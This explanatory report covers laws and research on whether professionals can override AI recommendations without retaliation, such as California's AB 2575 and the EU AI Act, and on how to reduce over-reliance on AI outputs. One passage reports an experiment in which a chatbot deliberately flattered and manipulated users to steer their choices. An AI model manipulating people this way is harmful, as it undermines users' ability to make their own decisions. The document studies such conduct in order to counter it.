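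People outside the industry also worried about accountability. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records an April committee discussion in which members thought the ban on retaliation might shift all professional accountability from employees to the employer. Legislators then added the clause about the standard of care. They also narrowed when staff could override the AI, from whenever it was "appropriate for the patient" to when it was necessary to meet that standard or obey the law.

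Ortega relied on this clause when she replied to the hospitals. She told Capitol Weekly that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care, and planned an amendment to clarify that employers could discipline staff for reasons other than an override. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association argued that the bill protected speaking up for patients, which nurses already have a duty to do. Before the governor made his decision, the association's president said in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses are the last line of defence against errors.

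The hospitals' example is less decisive than it looks. If a nurse dismissed a sepsis alert without examining the patient, the hospital could have disciplined her for failing to examine him. If she examined him carefully and found no sign of infection, her decision may have been reasonable even though the alert was right, and the hospital would have little reason to punish her.

The difficult case is a nurse who examines the patient but misreads the signs. The hospital would say it was correcting poor clinical judgement, while she could say it was punishing her for an override. The June text did not define retaliation, so a hospital might have worried that even compulsory retraining would count. The opponents were right that the bill would have produced some such disputes, but wrong to suggest that it left no room for discipline.

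### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, he objected in his veto message that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

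The word "solely" was a problem for employees too, because employers rarely dismiss someone for only one reason. NaviHealth's stated reasons for dismissing Amber Lynch included both her length-of-stay figures and late paperwork. Under a rule like AB 2575's, an employer with a second plausible reason could argue that the override was not its only reason. Legislators could avoid this by protecting staff whenever an override contributed to the penalty, though the hospitals would presumably have disliked that version even more.

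The second reason is harder to answer. Somebody has to judge a nurse's care to decide whether a hospital punished her for poor care or for overriding an alert. A labour agency could pay independent clinicians to advise it. A licensing board has the expertise, but its usual job is to decide who may practise, and it cannot normally give a dismissed nurse her job back.

The unions still won most of what they had asked for that day. Newsom signed seven of nine bills, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Two of the signed bills, AB 1979 and SB 947, address some of the same issues.

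### AB 1979 and the right to a clinician's judgement

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent professional judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). It also bars them from letting AI independently perform tasks that require a licence, or using it to direct unlicensed staff in performing those tasks.

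Holland & Knight describes a stronger duty than Sheppard does, which is to ensure that clinicians use independent judgement and not only that they are able to. Under Holland & Knight's reading, a hospital might have to act if its doctors approved every output within seconds, whereas under Sheppard's it might be enough that nothing prevented them from disagreeing. An earlier version would have required that no clinical decision be "based solely" on an output.

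The law does not specifically forbid employers to punish workers for overriding an AI system. Suppose a hospital lets nurses dismiss sepsis alerts but lowers the appraisal of anyone who dismisses more than 5 per cent of them. The nurses could argue that the hospital has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement. They might well be right, but the remedies the law firms describe are imposed mainly by professional licensing boards. A nurse who lost her job would probably have to rely on other employment law to get pay or reinstatement.

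It is also unclear what the law will change. World Journal's Chinese-language article *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which draws on a Mercury News report, says that neither a spokesman for the bill's author nor the nurses' union gave an example of a current use that the law would ban. The hospital association was neutral on the bill, as was the California Medical Association, which had opposed it until its author narrowed it.

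AB 1979 applies to care providers, while a 2024 law governs payment decisions. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) reports that the 2024 law prohibits state-regulated health plans from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary and requires a licensed professional to decide. UnitedHealth describes a similar division of labour in the Lokken case, in which only physicians can refuse payment. Such a rule determines who signs the refusal, but it does not stop an insurer from rewarding other staff for sending the physician more cases to refuse.

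SB 503, another of the signed bills, deals with biased medical software. From January 2027 it requires developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about intended uses, training data and foreseeable risks. AB 2575 would have let nurses request similar information. Under SB 503 the hospital receives it, so a nurse who wants to know whether an alert is reliable for her patients may still depend on what her manager passes on.

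### SB 947 and decisions to discipline staff

SB 947 covers employees in general, but it concerns software that employers use to judge them. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based only on an automated output. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review, a personnel file or the employee's work. The Los Angeles Times article *These new California laws test whether we still set the national agenda* (2026) likewise describes a ban on using such systems "solely" to discipline or fire people.

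Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He shared some of the concerns behind it but objected that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to National Law Review.

SB 947 should help an employee whom software has described incorrectly. If a monitoring system flags a caseworker as unproductive because it did not count her home visits, a manager who has to look for other evidence may discover the mistake. The law does much less for an employee when the software's data is accurate. If the software reports that she overrode 40 recommendations last month and her manager confirms the figure from her files, the employer has the corroboration it needs. The corroboration rule does not require anyone to decide whether she was right to override them.

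The manager who reviews the output is also relying on AI advice. She may have 30 flagged employees to review and little time for each. If she reads a supervisor's review that repeats the employee's agreement score, she is counting the same evidence twice. The research on over-reliance gives no reason to think that managers are immune.

### The Right to Override Act

Senator Edward Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the US Senate in October 2025. The bill would require health-care employers to let professionals promptly override an AI output when they judge this appropriate for the patient, and would forbid punishing them for doing so. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

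The bill is stronger than AB 2575 in several ways. Its definition of an adverse employment action includes dismissal, a bad appraisal, a heavier work schedule and the loss of a pay rise. It also covers professionals who make coverage decisions for health plans, so it could protect nurses who review claims for an insurer. It does not use the word "solely". For complaints to the Department of Labor, it uses the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The employee must show that the protected act contributed to the penalty, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the penalty anyway.

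An employee could also sue. The court could award her damages equal to her losses, including back pay, or up to three times that amount, plus statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each time her employer penalized her for an override. It could also order her employer to take her back while the case continued. The department could fine employers up to $76,987 per violation, and ten times as much for repeated violations.

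The bill would also restrict *override data*, meaning records of how closely someone follows the system. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing an identifiable professional's override data, except to inform a patient about her care or for use in legal proceedings. Managers could no longer post a ranking of who overrides the system most, and it would be hard for them to run targets for how often each person agrees with it. Employers could still review how well the AI system performs.

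This restriction makes it harder for the hospital to find a doctor whose overrides repeatedly harm patients, because doing so requires records about individuals. The hospital could investigate after a complaint, but it might miss a pattern that no single patient could see. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a manager could look at the records without passing them on.

The Act also depends more on the professional's own opinion than AB 2575 did. The test is whether she judges the override appropriate for the patient, which is close to the wording that California's legislators removed in April. The hospitals' complaint about accountability would therefore apply more strongly to the Act. The Act doesn't protect reliance on the AI, so a nurse who lost her job after reasonably following a faulty alert would have no claim under the ban on punishing overrides, although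 AB 2575 might have helped her.

### Oversight under European Union law

The EU's AI Act applies well beyond health care, and its list of high-risk uses includes software for choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override the output in any particular situation.

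Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gave a loan officer four seconds per application, or forbade her to depart from the score, would have trouble showing that she had this authority. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

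These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Neither article specifically prohibits an employer from penalising an employee for overriding the system. A loan officer who lost her bonus for doing so could argue that she never had the authority Article 26 requires. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report violations, but an officer who approves a loan against a score is not reporting a violation.

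The Platform Work Directive (2024) covers companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, which use software to allocate work and suspend accounts. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee these systems and to give those people the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

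EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the strength of the protection will depend partly on the remedies they choose. The directive's scope is also narrow. It covers an employee at a delivery company who restores a courier's account against the software's decision, but not a recruiter at an ordinary firm who rejects an AI ranking, although both are correcting a system that might deprive someone of a job.

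### A power to override and protection for using it

The laws show that the power to override an output is separate from protection for using that power. An employee has the power if the law and the software both let her depart from the output, and she has protection if her employer cannot lawfully punish her for doing so. If she has only the power, she may still follow outputs she thinks are wrong because she fears a bad appraisal.

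| Law or bill | Status | Power to override | Protection for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2575 | Vetoed 30 September 2026 | For staff giving direct patient care | Yes, if the override is the only reason for the penalty |
| AB 1979 | Effective 1 January 2027 | For licensed clinicians | No specific ban on penalties |
| SB 947 | Effective 1 July 2027 | None | Indirect, since an automated output alone cannot justify discipline |
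| Right to Override Act | Introduced October 2025 | For health-care professionals | Yes, including from bad appraisals |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | For people assigned to oversee high-risk systems | No specific ban on penalties |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | For people who oversee platforms' systems | Yes |

None of these laws protects a professional from a patient's lawsuit over a negligent override, and mock jurors have judged doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice. A ban on retaliation does little about a time quota, because the employer can discipline a slow reviewer for her speed without mentioning her overrides. It also doesn't give her the skill to notice that an output is wrong.

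### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, doubts that laws should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that do and concluded that the evidence suggests people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that such policies can therefore make matters worse, because they give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial systems, namely that a person will catch the mistakes, and make it easy to blame that person for any she misses.

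A benefits agency might, for example, buy software that wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten. If the law banned inaccurate software, the agency would have to fix it or not use it. If the law requires only that a caseworker can override each refusal, the agency can use the software unfixed and point to her as the safeguard. If she caught three in ten of the mistakes, 7 per cent of valid claimants would still lose money they were owed.

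Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Under this approach, a hospital with a weak sepsis alert would have to test how often nurses using the alert catch its mistakes. It could not just say that nurses are free to ignore it.

His first criticism is too broad if it means human oversight never works. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected for many wrong scores, and reviewers of default judgments caught most of an AI assistant's errors. These examples still support his demand for evidence, because other groups did much worse and only testing could have shown which would succeed.

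Green's argument is a stronger objection to AB 1979 and Article 14 than to a ban on retaliation. Giving a worker the power to override a system encourages the organisation to depend on her to catch its errors. A ban on retaliation does not imply that she will catch them, and it may help expose a bad system, because staff who are not afraid to override leave a record of where they disagree. An employer could still cite the ban as proof that its system is safe, so a regulator would need to find out how many of the system's errors staff had caught, counting the errors in decisions that nobody overrode.

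## What reduces over-reliance while leaving staff free to judge?

Better software can help staff who do not check an AI system's outputs or who trust them too much, but it does little for those who follow wrong outputs out of fear. Staff who are afraid need their employer to change its rules. Those changes would do little for staff who never open the file, because they do not know anything is wrong.

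### Deciding before seeing the output

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts quick, habitual thinking so that a person has to reason about a decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI system suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs:

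- They decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
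| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation. It did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals, apparently because people also rejected some good advice. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. If the same differences held in an office where the system was right 95 per cent of the time, forcing would prevent about one error per 100 cases and cause about five.

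Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding thought. In that group, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice fell from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the others it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The two reductions are similar enough that this is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

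For a reviewer with 96 files a day, a 30-second wait on each would take 48 minutes. Deciding each file properly before seeing the output would take far longer. If each file took 15 minutes, she could finish only 32 a day. An employer could instead require her to decide before seeing the output on a random tenth of files, which would also give it the record of unaided judgements it needs to measure reliance.

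Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that have improved reliance, though only one or two studies support each. A less encouraging result comes from *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery. Without protection, they followed its steering 71.7 per cent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent, but a version that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit. Each version had only 30 participants, and resisting manipulation may differ from noticing an unintentional error. Still, the experiment gives employers a reason to try a simple warning before requiring written replies.

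Another way to limit the burden is to interrupt people only when they are likely to over-rely. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a test of a forced pause that appeared only when users' trust in the AI was high. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. At work, this approach would depend on staff reporting their trust honestly, which they may not do if they think their manager wants them to like the system.

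### Showing reasons or showing evidence

Explanations meant to help people spot an AI's mistakes can make its wrong outputs more persuasive. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. Research cited in *Who Does What?* found that explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a language model was.

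Showing the system's confidence has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing confidence helped people match their reliance to the system's correctness, while written and visual explanations made no significant difference. But Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the methods with no effect, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation. A trial with 400 people, described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that the system only implied. Each reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

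*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, which would help explain these results. If so, an explanation should help when it makes the output easier to check. For example, a reviewer who reads "The claim has no proof of income" can check for that document, but if she reads "Similar claims are usually invalid", she has what sounds like a reason and nothing to look up.

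Putting the evidence beside the output can also make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two relevant documents a click away on the same screen. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, between 10 and 28 per cent of people clicked the links. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong.

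The type of explanation did not affect reliance, but it did affect how often people opened all the documents: 83 per cent of the time without a written explanation, compared with 55 to 57 per cent with one. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment does not show how much over-reliance they prevented. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of the AI's verdict, an option that a reviewer with a quota may not have.

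Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that even cognitive forcing usually explains only the machine's own answer. He proposes that systems instead help people test their own hypotheses by showing the evidence for and against each possible decision. A reviewer would see which documents support a claim and which count against it, without a recommendation to approve or refuse it.

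An AI system can still influence people's choices when it lists options instead of recommending one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared a recommended treatment with lists of treatments to consider or to avoid. Lists of treatments to consider shifted participants' choices towards the listed options by similar amounts whether the options were good or bad. Lists of treatments to avoid had little effect overall, but when the AI wrongly advised against a good plan, the share of participants choosing that plan fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

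### Reflection machines and defeaters

A *reflection machine* questions the user about an output instead of giving another answer. Jovchevski and colleagues describe versions for medical decision support. After the system recommends a diagnosis, the reflection machine might point out an inconsistency in the patient's data, then ask the doctor what else could explain the symptoms and what the system may have missed. The doctor answers and makes the decision.

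Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that staff might learn to type whatever ends the questions, and suggest varying the follow-up questions according to what the person writes. They also argue that reflection machines are less likely than other software to cause automation bias, because questions do not state facts. This argument is only partly convincing, because a question such as "Could this claimant be exaggerating?" suggests an answer. Researchers are exploring these tools in medicine and public safety, but Jovchevski and colleagues give no figures showing that the tools improve professional decisions. The disappointing result for written replies in *AI Watchdog* is a reason to test reflection machines before making them compulsory.

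A *defeater* is a warning that an output may not hold in this case. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the output's reliability, such as an applicant being unlike the people in the training data. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer, such as a blood test that points to another diagnosis. Buijsman and colleagues cite NarxCare, which can count painkillers bought for a pet towards the owner's risk score. A second program could highlight prescriptions from vets. Buijsman and colleagues say that empirical evidence for defeaters is still lacking, and Jovchevski and colleagues warn that staff may ignore defeaters if there are too many.

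The closest test so far is a randomised trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both signals together, so it cannot show whether the traffic light alone would have worked.

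It also planted errors in half of the cases, which makes a warning much more useful than it would be in most workplaces. Suppose a warning appears for 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 400 of 450 warnings are justified. If 1 per cent are wrong, only 8 of 107 warnings are justified. Staff who see 99 false warnings for every eight real ones may reasonably stop looking at the warnings.

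Buijsman and colleagues prefer, where possible, to stop using people to correct the AI. They cite a study of breast-cancer screening by Dembrower and colleagues, in which one radiologist and an AI system independently assessed each mammogram, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman had further tests. This detected more cancers and saved a lot of work. The radiologist never saw the AI's answer before judging, so she could not defer to it. The method suits screening, where a false alarm usually leads only to another test, but a benefits agency could not sensibly refuse every claim that either the caseworker or the system flagged.

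### Changing the employer's rules

In the override model, an employee's threshold is (b_o + f)/(b_o + b_f), where b_o is the blame for a wrong override, b_f is the blame for following a wrong output, and f is the extra burden of overriding. Suppose she starts with b_o = 8, b_f = 2 and f = 2. Half of f comes from a written form and half from a lower appraisal score. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen if her employer made four changes one after another.

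| Change | Quantity it affects | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Remove individual override rates from appraisals | f falls to 1 | 0.90 |
| Replace the form with a short list of reasons | f falls to 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Audit agreements as well as overrides | b_f rises to 6 | 0.61 |
| Judge wrong overrides by what she knew at the time | b_o falls to 6 | 0.54 |

Auditing the cases where she agrees with the AI has the largest effect here because she previously had little to lose by following a wrong output. On its own, it would lower the threshold from 1.00 to 0.71. An employer that removes the penalty for overriding but never audits these cases may therefore see little change.

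An audit of agreements, the cases where staff accepted the system's output, can be small. Suppose staff make 10,000 decisions and override the system in 200 of them. If auditors recheck a random 300 of the 9,800 agreements and find that 12 were wrong, the employer can estimate that about 390 agreements were wrong, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 230 to 670. The auditors should decide each case before they see the system's output, or they may make the same mistake as the staff. The employer also has to give staff enough time to check, because punishing a reviewer for missing errors in files she had three minutes to read adds to her fear without helping her find the errors.

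Measuring decision quality instead of agreement with the AI would remove the reward for following outputs that staff think are wrong. Accountability experiments by Skitka and colleagues partly support this, though not for professional pilots. Quality is harder to measure than agreement. NaviHealth could calculate every month how closely nursing-home stays matched its predictions, but it would have had to follow up with patients to find out whether they went home safely.

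Protected time mainly changes how sure the employee can be. After three minutes with a file, she may think there is a 60 per cent chance the output is wrong. After fifteen, she may have found the document that settles the question. But if she spent fifteen minutes on half of her files and three on each of the others, she could finish about 53 a day instead of 96. The employer could reserve the longer check for refusals, or for other decisions that would do serious harm if wrong.

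Staff could also help set the rules for overrides. For example, loan officers might propose that anyone may override a low score without asking a supervisor if the applicant has documented gig-economy income. This exception would lower f, and it would lower b_o because the employer would have approved the reason in advance. An audit could then show whether the exception improved decisions or only let staff keep a habit they liked.

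Apart from the accountability experiments, these rule changes are proposals, and nobody has yet tested the model's predictions about them.

### Would more freedom make decisions worse?

A rule that makes overriding easier could harm the people affected by the decisions, because more overrides can lead to more errors, as they did for most of the bail judges described earlier. This objection is strongest where the employer has tested the system on its own cases and found that staff seldom improve on its recommendations, and much weaker where the employer knows only how often staff agree with the system.

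Friction can also be dangerous in urgent work. A nurse should not have to answer three questions before she orders a blood test for a patient who may have sepsis. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines suit only decisions that allow some time for thought. In an emergency department, staff could use them beforehand to agree on when to distrust an alert, or afterwards to review difficult cases.

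Requiring staff to reflect also constrains them. An experienced caseworker may resent explaining herself to a machine, and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoyed demanding thought trusted and liked the forcing designs less. A requirement to reflect is still easier to defend than a requirement to agree, because it leaves her free to reach her own conclusion. That freedom depends on when the questions appear and who reads her answers. If she must write a two-minute explanation only when she overrides the tool, she will need a stronger reason to override it. Requiring the same explanation for every decision avoids this, because agreeing then takes as much work as overriding. If her manager can read her answers, she may also be more afraid to disagree.

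### Why is the override rate low?

Suppose staff at each of three benefits offices override 2 per cent of an AI system's outputs. In the first office, blind audits find that almost all the outputs staff accepted were correct, so the low override rate probably reflects good advice. In the second and third, 6 per cent of accepted outputs were wrong. In a confidential survey, staff in the second office say they rarely doubted the outputs they accepted, which suggests inattention or excess trust. Staff in the third say they often had doubts, which suggests that something made them reluctant to act on those doubts.

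Someone outside the management line should collect the answers and report only group results, because frightened employees will not admit their doubts to whoever appraises their work. The answers may also point to more than one cause, since employees who are afraid to override the AI can become inattentive.

| Question | Good advice | Inattention or excess trust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agreements were wrong when auditors rechecked them without seeing the output? | Few | Many | Many |
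| How often did staff privately doubt the outputs they followed? | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| When an output was wrong, had staff opened the evidence against it? | Too few cases to tell | Often not, or they discounted it | Often |
| Do staff catch wrong outputs in practice cases that managers cannot see? | Could go either way | Often not | Usually |
| Do overrides rise when managers stop tracking them by name? | Hardly | Hardly | Noticeably |
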